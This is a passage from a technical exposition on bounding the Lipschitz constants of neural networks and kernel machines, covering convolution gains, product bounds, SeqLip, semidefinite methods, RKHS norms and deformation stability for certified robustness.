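which is 0 at ω = 0 and 4 at ω = π. Direct calculation gives the same result. A constant signal c becomes −c + 2c − c = 0, and the alternating signal +1, −1, +1, −1 becomes +4, −4, +4, −4. The gain is 4. A single bright pixel would suggest a smaller figure, because it becomes −1, 2, −1, which is only √6 or about 2.45 times as long.

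With C input channels and D filters, the layer has a D × C matrix at each frequency instead of a single number, and the gain is the largest singular value of any of these matrices. Computing the gain of a layer with 64 filters on a CIFAR-10 image then takes 1,024 matrices of size 64 × 3 instead of the single huge matrix described earlier. Zero padding can't raise the gain above the maximum over all frequencies, because it is equivalent to a wrap-around convolution on a larger image with some inputs held at zero and some outputs discarded.

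A stride merges frequencies through aliasing. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) handles this by joining the matrices of all the frequencies that a stride of Δ makes indistinguishable, which gives a D × CΔ² matrix. With a stride of 2, the gain of (−1, 2, −1) falls from 4 to 2√2, or about 2.83, because an alternating input still produces values of 4 but half as many. The printed formula appears to contain a slip, since it has a factor of 1/Δ² where the calculation requires 1/Δ. For a filter with a single weight of 1 and a stride of 2, which just copies a quarter of the pixels, the printed formula gives a gain of ½ instead of 1.

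The power method avoids Fourier transforms. It starts with a random vector v, repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where M is the layer's matrix, and rescales it to length 1 each time. The vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux noticed that MᵀMv is the gradient of ½‖Mv‖², so ordinary deep-learning software can compute it without building M. The error after T steps shrinks in proportion to (σ₂/σ₁)^T, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, so convergence is slow if they are close. The estimate approaches the gain from below, so it is unsafe to use in a certificate if the method stops early.

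Gram iteration approaches the gain from above. It replaces M with MᵀM and repeats this on the result, for t rounds in all, which raises each singular value to the power 2^t. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its largest singular value, so the 2^t-th root of the final matrix's Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the gain. This bound is at most r^(1/2^(t+1)) times the gain, where r is the number of nonzero singular values. For a 64 by 64 matrix, it is at most 8 times the gain at the start, 7% above it after five rounds and 0.2% above it after ten. For a convolution, one applies the procedure to the small matrix at each frequency.

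### Two filters and a ReLU

Suppose a network chains K layers with gains L₁ to L_K. The last layer lengthens the change that enters it by at most L_K, the layer before it by at most L_(K−1), and so on back to the image, so

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_K · L_(K−1) · … · L₁ · ‖δ‖.

This is the product bound. It equals the true Lipschitz constant only if some change suffers the worst case in every layer at once.

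A network without biases has two layers with the filter (−1, 2, −1) and a ReLU between them. The gains are 4, 1 and 4, so the product bound is 16. If an image of zeros changes by a faint alternating pattern, +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε, the first layer turns that pattern into +4ε, −4ε, +4ε, −4ε. ReLU sets the negative values to zero and leaves 4ε, 0, 4ε, 0, which is a constant 2ε plus an alternating pattern of size 2ε. The second layer removes the constant and multiplies the alternating pattern by 4, so the change reaches size 8ε, 8 times its original size.

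If the first layer has a bias of 1 and the input is a constant image, the filter removes the constant and every value that reaches the ReLU is 1. Adding the alternating pattern to the image changes these values to 1 + 4ε and 1 − 4ε. Both are positive when ε is below ¼, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The second layer removes the 1 and multiplies the pattern by 4 again, so the pattern grows by a factor of 16 in total. With a bias of −1, both values are negative for the same ε, so ReLU sets them to 0 and the pattern disappears. All three networks have the same filters and product bound.

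The factor of 8 describes one change to one image, not the Lipschitz constant of the network without biases. For a signal of 32 values, some images make the first layer's output positive everywhere except at one position. Near such an image, ReLU blocks almost nothing, and an alternating change grows by a factor of 15.6.

ReLU can also raise the growth above what the filters would produce alone. Suppose the second filter is (1, 2, 1) instead, which multiplies a constant by 4 and removes an alternating pattern. If every ReLU is active, the two filters together multiply a wave of frequency ω by 4 sin²ω, so nothing grows by more than a factor of 4. At the zero image without biases, however, ReLU turns the alternating pattern into one that is half constant, and the second filter enlarges the constant part, so the total growth is a factor of 8.

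### Gains of the other layers

Tanh and softplus have a gain of 1, like ReLU. Luo and colleagues correct two published gains, lowering the sigmoid's from 1 to ¼ and the softmax's from 1 to ½. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a gain of about 1.13, so the gains of 20 GELU layers multiply to about 11.5.

Max pooling has a gain greater than 1 when its windows overlap, although Szegedy and colleagues assign it a gain of 1. AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, pools over 3 by 3 windows that move two positions at a time. One large value can be the maximum of four windows and appear four times in the output, which gives a gain of 2.

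Batch normalisation rescales each channel with statistics gathered during training. Once training has finished, it computes

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β,

where μ and σ² are the channel's stored mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gain is the largest value of |γ| / √(σ² + ε) over the channels. A channel with γ = 1 and a variance of 0.01 has a gain of about 10. With ε at the common setting of 0.00001, a channel that hardly varied in training can reach 316. Multiplying the two gains of a convolution and the normalisation after it may overstate their joint effect, because the channel with the largest factor need not be the one that the convolution stretches most. It is tighter to scale each filter by its channel's factor and compute the gain of the merged layer.

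A residual block adds its input x to the output of its inner layers, φ(x), so its gain is at most 1 plus the gain of φ. If φ has a gain of 1 in each of twenty blocks, the product bound is 2²⁰, or about a million. The true gain can be far lower. If φ(x) = −x/2, the block halves every change, although its bound is 1.5.

Dot-product attention is the exception noted earlier, with no finite gain over unbounded inputs. It replaces each token (one item of the input sequence) with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights come from a softmax of dot products between tokens, so the input itself determines the matrix that multiplies it. Consider three tokens that are single numbers, q, t and −t, with all learned weights equal to 1. The new value of the first token is

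(q·e^(q²) + t·e^(qt) − t·e^(−qt)) / (e^(q²) + e^(qt) + e^(−qt)).

At q = 0, the slope of the weighted average with respect to q is (1 + 2t²)/3. The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and it grows without limit as t increases. A small change in q shifts weight between two distant tokens, and the average moves more when they are further apart. On a bounded region, the gain is finite. Luo and colleagues reproduce a bound for inputs within a distance δ of zero. For large δ, this bound grows with δ² and with the square root of the number of tokens.

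### Eight gains for AlexNet

Szegedy and colleagues were the first to compute a product bound of this kind for a large image classifier. They give the following gains for AlexNet's layers, to which the last column adds the running product:

| Layer | Gain | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
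| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

No single layer is extreme, but together they allow a change to grow almost 800,000-fold. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a margin of 10 then certifies a radius of 0.000009. Changing one colour value of one pixel by one step out of 255 moves the image 440 times that radius.

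The figure of 790,000 excludes AlexNet's normalisation layers. It also assigns the three overlapping pooling layers a factor of 1, though they could contribute a factor of up to 8. The first convolution has a stride of 4, so if its gain of 2.75 came from the formula as printed, the correct value would be 11. The true product bound may therefore be considerably larger.

Szegedy and colleagues warn that although a small upper bound would prove a network stable, a large one does not prove it unstable. Their evidence of instability in AlexNet came from searching directly for adversarial perturbations, and they found one for every image they tried.

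### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A two-layer ReLU network with a single output has the form f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x). Its gradient at an image is the sum of the vectors aᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are active there. The Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest such sum, so finding it means finding the subset of active neurons that produces that sum. With 100 neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰.

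Choosing vectors greedily does not work, because a vector that shortens the sum now may lengthen it once others are added. Scaman and Virmaux use this structure in the hardness proof mentioned earlier. They start from a problem known to be NP-hard, maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, and build a two-layer network whose Lipschitz constant gives the answer. Each corner of the cube corresponds to one pattern of active and inactive neurons. With biases and further layers, many patterns never occur for any image, and a method has to rule them out or accept a bound that is too large.

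### AutoLip and SeqLip

Scaman and Virmaux offer two approximations of the Lipschitz constant. One of them, AutoLip, extends the product bound to any function that a program computes in steps. It goes through the steps in order and bounds how sensitive each step's result is to the original input. For each earlier result that a step uses, AutoLip multiplies the step's largest possible slope with respect to that result by the result's own bound, then adds up these products. For a plain chain of layers, this gives the product of the gains. AutoLip doesn't account for cancellation, so it assigns x − x a constant of 2 instead of 0.

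SeqLip takes into account how consecutive layers line up. The singular value decomposition writes each layer's matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the coordinate axes and another rotation. A change grows by the full product of two gains only if it leaves the first layer along the direction that the second layer stretches most. Between the layers the activation function can only multiply each coordinate by a number from 0 to 1, which can't turn one direction into an arbitrary other one. SeqLip divides each inner stretch equally between the piece before it and the piece after it. Each piece then contains one activation layer, and SeqLip finds the worst pattern of slopes for that piece alone:

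L ≤ Πᵢ max over σ of ‖Sᵢ₊₁ · Vᵢ₊₁ᵀ · diag(σ) · Uᵢ · Sᵢ‖.

Here Uᵢ and Vᵢ₊₁ hold the output directions of one layer and the input directions of the next, Sᵢ and Sᵢ₊₁ hold each piece's share of the stretches, and σ lists the slopes.

To estimate how much the bound could shrink, Scaman and Virmaux suppose that each layer has one dominant direction and that these directions are random. If u is the output direction of one layer and v is the input direction of the next, the activation between them passes on the most when it keeps only the coordinates where u and v have the same sign. In high dimensions, the products of u and v on those coordinates add up to 1/π, so each activation layer reduces the bound by a factor of about 3.14. With five linear layers and four activations between them, the bound shrinks by a factor of π⁴, or about 97. Trained layers have several strong directions and are not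 independent, so this is close to the largest reduction one can expect.

They tested both methods on fully connected networks trained on data with two input dimensions, on convolutional networks trained on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), and on AlexNet:

| Network | AutoLip | SeqLip | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| Fully connected, 7 layers | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
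| Fully connected, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |
| MNIST convolutional, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| MNIST convolutional, 7 layers | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| MNIST convolutional, 10 layers | 4.5 million | 820,000 | 107.8 |
| AlexNet | 36.2 million | 5.45 million | – |

The fully connected networks are the most informative because they have only two inputs, so a fine grid search can cover the whole plane and come close to the true constant. The product bound is five times too large at four layers and more than 1,100 times too large at ten. SeqLip gives a tighter bound, but it is still about 140 times too large at ten layers. For the convolutional networks, the lower bounds come from a random search that did poorly on the small networks, so the true constants could be well above those bounds. Scaman and Virmaux do not establish whether AlexNet's constant is close to either figure.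 Their figure of 36 million differs from the 790,000 reported by Szegedy and colleagues partly because the two groups used different weights.

SeqLip can try every pattern only for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For larger layers, Scaman and Virmaux search for the maximum by gradient ascent, and for the convolutional networks they also keep only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Both shortcuts can make the result too small, so SeqLip's figures for large networks are not strict guarantees. Gradient ascent came within 1% of the right answer wherever they could check it.

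### Semidefinite bounds

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses the fact that a ReLU's output never moves in the opposite direction to its input, which a gain of 1 alone doesn't guarantee. When the input changes by v, the output changes by some p between 0 and v, so p(v − p) ≥ 0. The method looks for a combination of these inequalities, one per neuron, that proves a bound on the whole network.

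One can do a small case by hand. Let

f(x) = max(0, 3x + b) − max(0, 2x + c).

The first layer has weights 3 and 2, the second 1 and −1, so the product bound is √13 · √2, or about 5.1. Suppose x changes by h, and the two ReLU outputs change by p and q. Then

9h² − (p − q)² = 2p(3h − p) + 3q(2h − q) + (3h − p − q)² + q².

The first two terms on the right are nonnegative by the ReLU inequality, and the last two are nonnegative because they are squares. The size of the output change p − q is therefore at most 3 times the size of h. The slope equals 3 wherever only the first neuron is active, so no smaller bound can hold for all biases b and c.

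For a real network, semidefinite programming, a type of optimisation in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, finds the multipliers (here 2 and 3) and the smallest valid bound. An early version also used multipliers that couple different neurons, but counterexamples showed that it can fail. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) instead gives each neuron its own multiplier, as in the example above.

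Semidefinite bounds can be loose because they do not depend on a network's biases. Kuang, Xu and colleagues prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) that changing only the biases can move a two-layer network's true Lipschitz constant from 0 to a value proportional to its width. The biases have a similar effect in a network of 100 neurons that sums 50 ramps, each built from two ReLUs and rising by 1 over a distance of 1. The product bound is 10 · 10 = 100. The steepest slope is 50 if the biases make all the ramps start at the same point, but 1 if each ramp starts where the previous one ends. Any bound that does not depend on the biases must be at least 50 in both cases.

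Kuang and colleagues also explain how much of the looseness comes from the choice among weights that give the same function. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but it can change both layers' gains. Poorly chosen scale factors can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. For a three-layer network trained on MNIST, optimising the factors lowered the bound from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A semidefinite method called ECLipsE reached 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of the semidefinite method's improvement.

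### Estimation in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on semidefinite bounds tries to reduce the computation they require for deep networks. LipSDP's matrix grows with every layer. ECLipsE splits the problem into a sequence of small ones, passing a single matrix from each layer to the next, so its running time grows in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adds that its memory use does not grow with depth.

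*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extended the method to local Lipschitz constants. For a ball around one input, the algorithm bounds the values that each neuron can receive. If a ReLU's input can't change sign within the ball, its slope there is fixed at 0 or 1, and the algorithm uses that slope in the next step. The local bound therefore depends on the network's biases, unlike the global one. On randomly generated networks, SeqLip failed to finish within ten minutes on five layers of 40 neurons, whereas the new algorithms handled 70 layers.

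Local bounds were far smaller than the global bound in one random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The global bound, a product over the layers, was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, but the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball of inputs was 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the certified local bound fell steeply once the radius reached 1/25, then approached the Jacobian norm. Random weights may exaggerate the effect. On a network trained on MNIST with a penalty on its Jacobian, the average radius certified with local bounds was 6.14 times as large as that certified with the product bound of 236. Determining how sensitive trained networks are at real images requires measurements at those images.

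Among the available methods, those that give more certain results require more computation. CLEVER, one of the less demanding methods, samples gradients near an image and uses extreme-value statistics to estimate the largest one, without a guarantee. Exact methods use integer programming or divide the input region into ever smaller parts, and their running time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Kuang and colleagues mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel and colleagues that combines such an exponential search with semidefinite bounds to make the bounds tighter.

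Convolutional networks remain difficult for semidefinite methods because their layers are wide. For the layer of 64 filters on a CIFAR-10 image, a square matrix with one row per output has 4.3 billion entries, or 34 gigabytes at double precision. Researchers have adapted semidefinite bounds to convolutions, but Xu and Sivaranjani tested only fully connected networks and left convolutional ones to future work. Computing the product bound takes only one gain per layer, and training can make the bound tighter, as a chain of linear layers shows. If one layer multiplies a coordinate by 10 and the next divides it by 10, while both leave another coordinate alone, the pair returns its input unchanged, but its product bound is 10. Kuang and colleagues prove that when such a chain computes the identity, the smallest possible product bound is 1, and that the chain reaches it only if every layer stretches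 all directions equally. Networks whose layers are all constrained to a gain of 1 rely on the same principle.

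## How kernel methods limit variation with a norm penalty

An upper bound on a deep network's Lipschitz constant takes effort to compute and can be far larger than the constant itself. Kernel methods, an older family of machine-learning models, assign each function they can learn an RKHS norm, a number that limits how fast the function varies. The training objective includes this norm, and a short formula gives its exact value after training.

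### Kernels and feature maps

A kernel k(x, z) measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖² / (2s²)).

The Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs a distance s apart and 0.01 for inputs 3s apart. The width s determines how close inputs must be to count as similar.

A kernel k must also have a feature map Φ, which turns each input into a vector so that k(x, z) is the inner product ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩. For example, if x and z are single numbers, the kernel (1 + xz)² expands to 1 + 2xz + x²z². This is the dot product of (1, √2·x, x²) and (1, √2·z, z²), so Φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²). A linear function of these three features is a quadratic function of x, so a method that could only fit straight lines can now fit parabolas. The Gaussian kernel's feature vectors have infinitely many entries, but we don't have to compute them because the calculations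 use only their inner products, which k gives directly.

The functions f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2021) defines the RKHS norm of f, written ‖f‖_H, as the length of the shortest vector w that produces f. In the quadratic example, a + bx + cx² comes from w = (a, b/√2, c), so its norm is √(a² + b²/2 + c²). With the Gaussian kernel, a bump k(·, z) centred on z comes from w = Φ(z), so its norm is 1, because ⟨Φ(z), Φ(z)⟩ = k(z, z) = 1.

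### From the norm to a Lipschitz constant

Let w be the shortest vector that produces f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|f(x) − f(y)| = |⟨w, Φ(x) − Φ(y)⟩| ≤ ‖f‖_H · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖.

The function therefore changes by at most its norm times the distance between the two mapped inputs. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, describes this result as folklore. It holds for every kernel, and the kernel also gives the distance:

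‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y).

For the Gaussian kernel and two inputs a distance r apart, the right-hand side is 2 − 2·exp(−r²/(2s²)). Since 1 − e^(−u) is never more than u, this is at most r²/s². The mapped inputs are then at most r/s apart, and

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (‖f‖_H / s) · ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of f is at most ‖f‖_H / s. For the single bump, this bound is 1/s and the steepest slope is 0.61/s. The one-variable function (x/s)·exp(−x²/(2s²)) also has norm 1, but its slope at zero is 1/s, so no factor smaller than 1/s works for every function.

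A function can have a large norm without being steep, just as a network can have a large product bound without being unstable. In one dimension, the Gaussian kernel's norm weights a wave of frequency ω by exp(s²ω²/4), whereas the wave's slope grows in proportion to ω. A ripple with wavelength s has about 19,000 times the norm of a very low-frequency wave of the same height and extent. Adding a faint ripple to a function can therefore greatly increase its norm while hardly changing its slope.

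If the sign of f decides between two classes, the prediction at x cannot change unless the value of f changes by at least |f(x)|. The certified radius is therefore at least |f(x)| · s / ‖f‖_H.

### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits n training points x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ by minimising

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖_H²

over all functions in the RKHS. The first term measures the error on the data. The second is the norm penalty, and its weight λ sets the balance between the two. Some texts average the errors instead of summing them, which makes the same λ act n times as strongly.

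The RKHS of a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, but the best function always has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · k(x, xᵢ).

This is the representer theorem. The proof splits w into a linear combination of the vectors Φ(xᵢ) and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part does not affect the value of f at any training point, but it makes w longer, so the minimiser has no perpendicular part.

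Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training points. The fitted values are then Kα, and the squared norm is αᵀKα. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

(K + λI) α = y.

Solving one linear system gives the coefficients, which are then used to compute the exact norm. A direct solution takes on the order of n³ operations. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, K has 3.6 billion entries, and n³ is about 2 × 10¹⁴. Convolutional networks have no comparable formula for the norm, so *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (Bietti, Mialon and colleagues, 2019) uses upper and lower bounds.

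### Two nearby points with opposite labels

Take two training points 0.1s apart, one labelled +1 and the other −1, and use the Gaussian kernel. The kernel value between them is c = exp(−0.005), or about 0.995. By symmetry the coefficients are a and −a, and the linear system reduces to

a = 1 / (1 − c + λ).

The fitted values are ±a(1 − c), and the norm is a·√(2(1 − c)).

Without a penalty, a is about 200, and the function fits both labels exactly with a norm of 20.0. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 20.0/s, and it cannot be much less, because the function falls by 2 over a distance of 0.1s. No function in the space can fit both labels exactly with a smaller norm, because the mapped points are only 0.0999 apart and 2 / 0.0999 is 20.0.

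With λ = 0.1, a falls to 9.5, the norm to 0.95 and the fitted values to about ±0.05. The Lipschitz constant is at most 0.95/s. The solution is smooth because it barely fits the data. Its objective value is 1.905, just below the value of 2 for the zero function. The exact fit has an objective value of 40.1, all from the penalty.

The same penalty hardly affects two points with the same label. If both labels are +1, each fitted value is (1 + c) / (1 + c + λ), or 0.95 for λ = 0.1:

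| Penalty weight λ | Fitted values, opposite labels | Norm, opposite labels | Fitted values, same labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 20.0 | 1 |
| 0.001 | ±0.83 | 16.7 | 0.9995 |
| 0.01 | ±0.33 | 6.7 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | ±0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | ±0.005 | 0.10 | 0.67 |

Changing λ only rescales the function, so the smaller slope does not make the classification of the two opposite points more stable. The boundary stays halfway between the points, and the certified radius is 0.05s for every λ.

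The penalty moves the decision boundary past a training point when other data outweigh that point's label. Suppose ten training points share one position and have the label +1, and a single point 0.1s away has the label −1, perhaps by mistake. An exact fit still needs a norm of 20.0 and gives the ten points a certified radius of 0.05s. With λ = 0.1, the fitted value is 0.83 at the ten points and 0.66 at the single point, so the function now classifies all eleven as +1. The norm falls to 1.85, and the certified radius around the ten points grows to 0.45s.

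### The penalty as protection against a worst case

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, connect the norm to adversarial perturbations. They let an adversary move the mapped point Φ(x) by up to a distance δ in any direction. The value of f can then move by up to δ‖f‖_H, so the largest squared error is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖_H)².

With the Gaussian kernel, an input change of length r moves the mapped point by at most r/s, so setting δ = r/s covers every such change. For the two points with opposite labels, r = 0.1s gives a worst-case squared error of 4.0 for the exact fit and 1.10 for the ridge solution with λ = 0.1. Without any perturbation, the exact fit has the lower error, 0 compared with 0.91 for the ridge solution. The bound is usually pessimistic, because most directions in feature space do not correspond to any change in the input.

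Ribeiro and colleagues train directly on this worst-case error by solving a series of reweighted ridge regressions. Their δ can be set without knowing how noisy the labels are, and the default often performed about as well as ridge regression with λ chosen by cross-validation. Their printed formula for converting feature distances to input distances with a Gaussian kernel appears to mistakenly use δ in place of δ². For δ = 0.1, it gives an input radius of 0.32s instead of 0.10s, which would overstate the protection about threefold.

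### Large norms behind good test accuracy

The penalty limits variation only if λ is large enough to matter. Practitioners often get their best test accuracy with a tiny λ or none at all, and the norm can then become very large. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, study this case for Gaussian kernels. They assume that the labels are partly random and that a function classifies all n training points correctly, a fixed share of them by at least some margin. With high probability, its norm then exceeds

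A · exp(B · n^(1/d)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and A and B are positive constants. The growth is nearly exponential when d is small. For MNIST images, however, d is 784, and doubling the data raises n^(1/d) by only 0.09%, so the theorem alone reveals little about images.

Their experiments are more informative. In one, they created two well-separated classes in 50 dimensions and randomly changed 1% of the labels. The norm of the fitted function rose more than tenfold, as one would expect if many points with wrong labels have close neighbours with correct ones, but the test error stayed near the lowest possible level. On MNIST, 1% label noise also raised the norm considerably. On TIMIT, a set of speech sounds that are hard to tell apart, even 10% label noise had little effect on the norm, probably because the original labels already required a large one.

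Belkin and colleagues point out that the norm of an exact fit grows without limit as data accumulate, even if every label is correct. This happens because a perfect classifier jumps from −1 to +1 at the class boundary, and no function in a Gaussian RKHS can jump. Test accuracy hardly depended on the norm in their experiments, so it is not a reliable way to detect this growth.

### Kernel machines under attack

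Support vector machines combine the same norm penalty with a different error term, and they can also be fooled by optimised input changes. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) found those with Gaussian kernels harder to fool than those with linear kernels.

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive comparison with neural networks, and its results are more favourable to kernel machines. Both kinds of model were attacked on small greyscale images of clothing, Japanese characters and digits. As the perturbations grew, kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than conventionally trained networks. Attacks that do not use gradients gave no sign that the kernel machines only appeared robust because of misleading gradients.

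The norm penalty does not seem to explain this advantage. On the Japanese characters, with each pixel changed by up to 40 steps out of 255, accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | 73.4% |
| LeNet (a small convolutional network), trained on perturbed images | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, trained on perturbed images | 20.1% |
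| Gaussian support vector machine | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | 12.5% |

Yadav and colleagues tuned a penalty weight for the two models at the bottom. For the model at the top, they tuned the kernel width and the learning rate instead, and it was less accurate on unperturbed images than almost all the others. When they varied λ in ridge regression, robustness hardly changed until λ was large, at which point accuracy on unperturbed images fell. In the two-point example, λ rescales the function without moving its boundary, which is one way robustness can stay nearly the same as λ changes.

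Narrower kernels were more robust in the tests, which the bound ‖f‖_H / s does not predict. If two points with opposite labels are 0.1 apart, reducing s from 1 to 0.1 lowers the norm of an exact fit from 20.0 to 2.25, but slightly raises the bound, from 20.0 to 22.5. Less smooth kernels were also more robust, such as the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − z‖/s), which has a sharp peak where the Gaussian has a rounded top.

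These results may not extend to harder images. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by at most about 4 percentage points, while LeNet matched the kernel machines under Euclidean perturbations and beat them under the maximum norm. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks developed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines. Earlier work found Gaussian support vector machines fragile, a result that Yadav and colleagues attribute partly to tuning.

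### Kernels with only a Hölder bound

The Laplacian kernel did well in those tests even though its norm gives a weaker guarantee. For two inputs a distance r apart, the squared distance between the mapped inputs is 2 − 2·exp(−r/s), which is at most 2r/s. The central inequality then gives

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖_H · √(2r/s).

This is a Hölder bound with exponent ½. If the perturbation shrinks 100-fold, this bound shrinks only 10-fold, while a Lipschitz bound would shrink 100-fold. Fiedler proves a bound of this kind for every Lipschitz kernel. The Laplacian kernel is Lipschitz because the slope of each bump is at most 1/s.

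The norm of a Laplacian function does not bound its Lipschitz constant. Let w be the vector of length 1 that points from Φ(y) to Φ(x). The function defined by w has norm 1, and its values at x and y differ by exactly the distance between Φ(x) and Φ(y). For inputs 0.0001s apart, that distance is 0.014, so the average slope is 141/s. This slope grows without limit as the inputs move closer together.

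A trained Laplacian machine is Lipschitz because it is a finite sum of Lipschitz kernel functions, but its Lipschitz constant cannot be inferred from its norm. Fitting the two points 0.1s apart takes a norm of 4.6 with the Laplacian kernel and 20.0 with the Gaussian, though both functions fall by 2 over the same distance. Norms from different kernels therefore cannot be compared as measures of smoothness.

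The neural tangent kernel of a ReLU network has the same weakness. Neural tangent kernels describe extremely wide networks whose weights barely change during training. The network's output is then nearly linear in the changes to the weights, and its gradient with respect to the weights serves as the feature map. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) proves that this map is not Lipschitz for a two-layer ReLU network.

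The cause is the corner in ReLU. The gradient with respect to a first-layer neuron's weights is proportional to the input if the neuron is active and zero if it is not, so it jumps when the neuron switches. Rotating an input of length 1 by a small angle θ switches a share θ/π of randomly initialised neurons. Each switch adds a fixed amount to the squared distance between the mapped inputs, so the distance itself grows with √θ. For inputs of length 1, Bietti and Mairal prove that

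‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ √‖x − y‖ + 2‖x − y‖.

A function of norm 1 can change by at most 0.12 between inputs 0.01 apart, and by up to 0.0102 between inputs 0.0001 apart. The construction used for the Laplacian kernel yields a function of norm 1 with an average slope of about 80 between inputs 0.0001 apart, and about 8,000 between inputs 0.00000001 apart.

A Hölder bound still certifies a radius, though a smaller one. If |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ √r, where r is the distance between x and y, and the score f(x) is 0.1, the sign cannot change within a distance of 0.01. The corresponding Lipschitz bound, |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ r, would certify a radius of 0.1.

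Smooth activation functions remove the problem. With softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, the feature map has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1.75 for inputs of length 1. Training only the last layer of a ReLU network also removes it, because the features that jump come from training the first layer's weights. The resulting kernel has a feature map with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its RKHS is smaller and approximates general Lipschitz functions less efficiently. Bietti and Mairal describe this as a trade-off between smoothness and approximation.

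ReLU networks of finite width lie outside the RKHS of the neural tangent kernel, so even the Hölder bound does not apply to them. Bietti and Mairal suggest that this may contribute to the networks' instability under adversarial perturbations, but they do not test the idea.

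## Convolutional networks treated as kernel functions

The Gaussian and Laplacian kernels of the previous section compare images pixel by pixel, so a small norm does little to limit how much a function changes when an image shifts or moves in other ways. A kernel suited to images needs a feature map that changes only slightly when the image moves or bends. Such maps can be built from convolutional network operations, and ordinary networks with learned filters obey a closely related stability bound.

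### Stability under warping

A warp moves the content of an image x by a displacement τ(u) that can differ from point to point:

x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)).

If τ is constant, the warp is a shift. Otherwise it stretches or squeezes the image, and the Jacobian ∇τ measures by how much. Stretching a 224-pixel-wide image sideways by 1% about its centre moves the left and right edges by 1.12 pixels, and the norm of ∇τ is 0.01 everywhere.

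Complete invariance to warps would be harmful. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out that a warp can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7. They require instead that the output Φ change in proportion to the size of the warp:

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C · ‖x‖ · max |∇τ|.

This is deformation stability, a Lipschitz condition in which the size of the warp replaces the distance between the images. It implies translation invariance, because ∇τ is zero for a shift. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) originally defined it with an extra term for the second derivatives of τ, which is negligible for smooth warps.

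Translation invariance does not imply deformation stability, as the magnitudes of an image's Fourier coefficients show. A circular shift changes only the phases of the coefficients, not their magnitudes. But stretching a pure wave with 100 cycles across the image by 1% leaves 99 cycles. Each wave has a single nonzero coefficient, and the stretch moves it to a different position, so the two lists of magnitudes differ by √2 times their norm, as much as those of any two unrelated waves. The same stretch applied to a wave with one cycle changes the magnitudes by about 2%. Mallat shows that the change grows in proportion to the frequency, so no constant C works for all images.

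Another way to remove shifts is to move every image so that a landmark, such as the strongest response of a filter, always lands in the same place. Bruna and Mallat prove that this method has the same instability at high frequencies.

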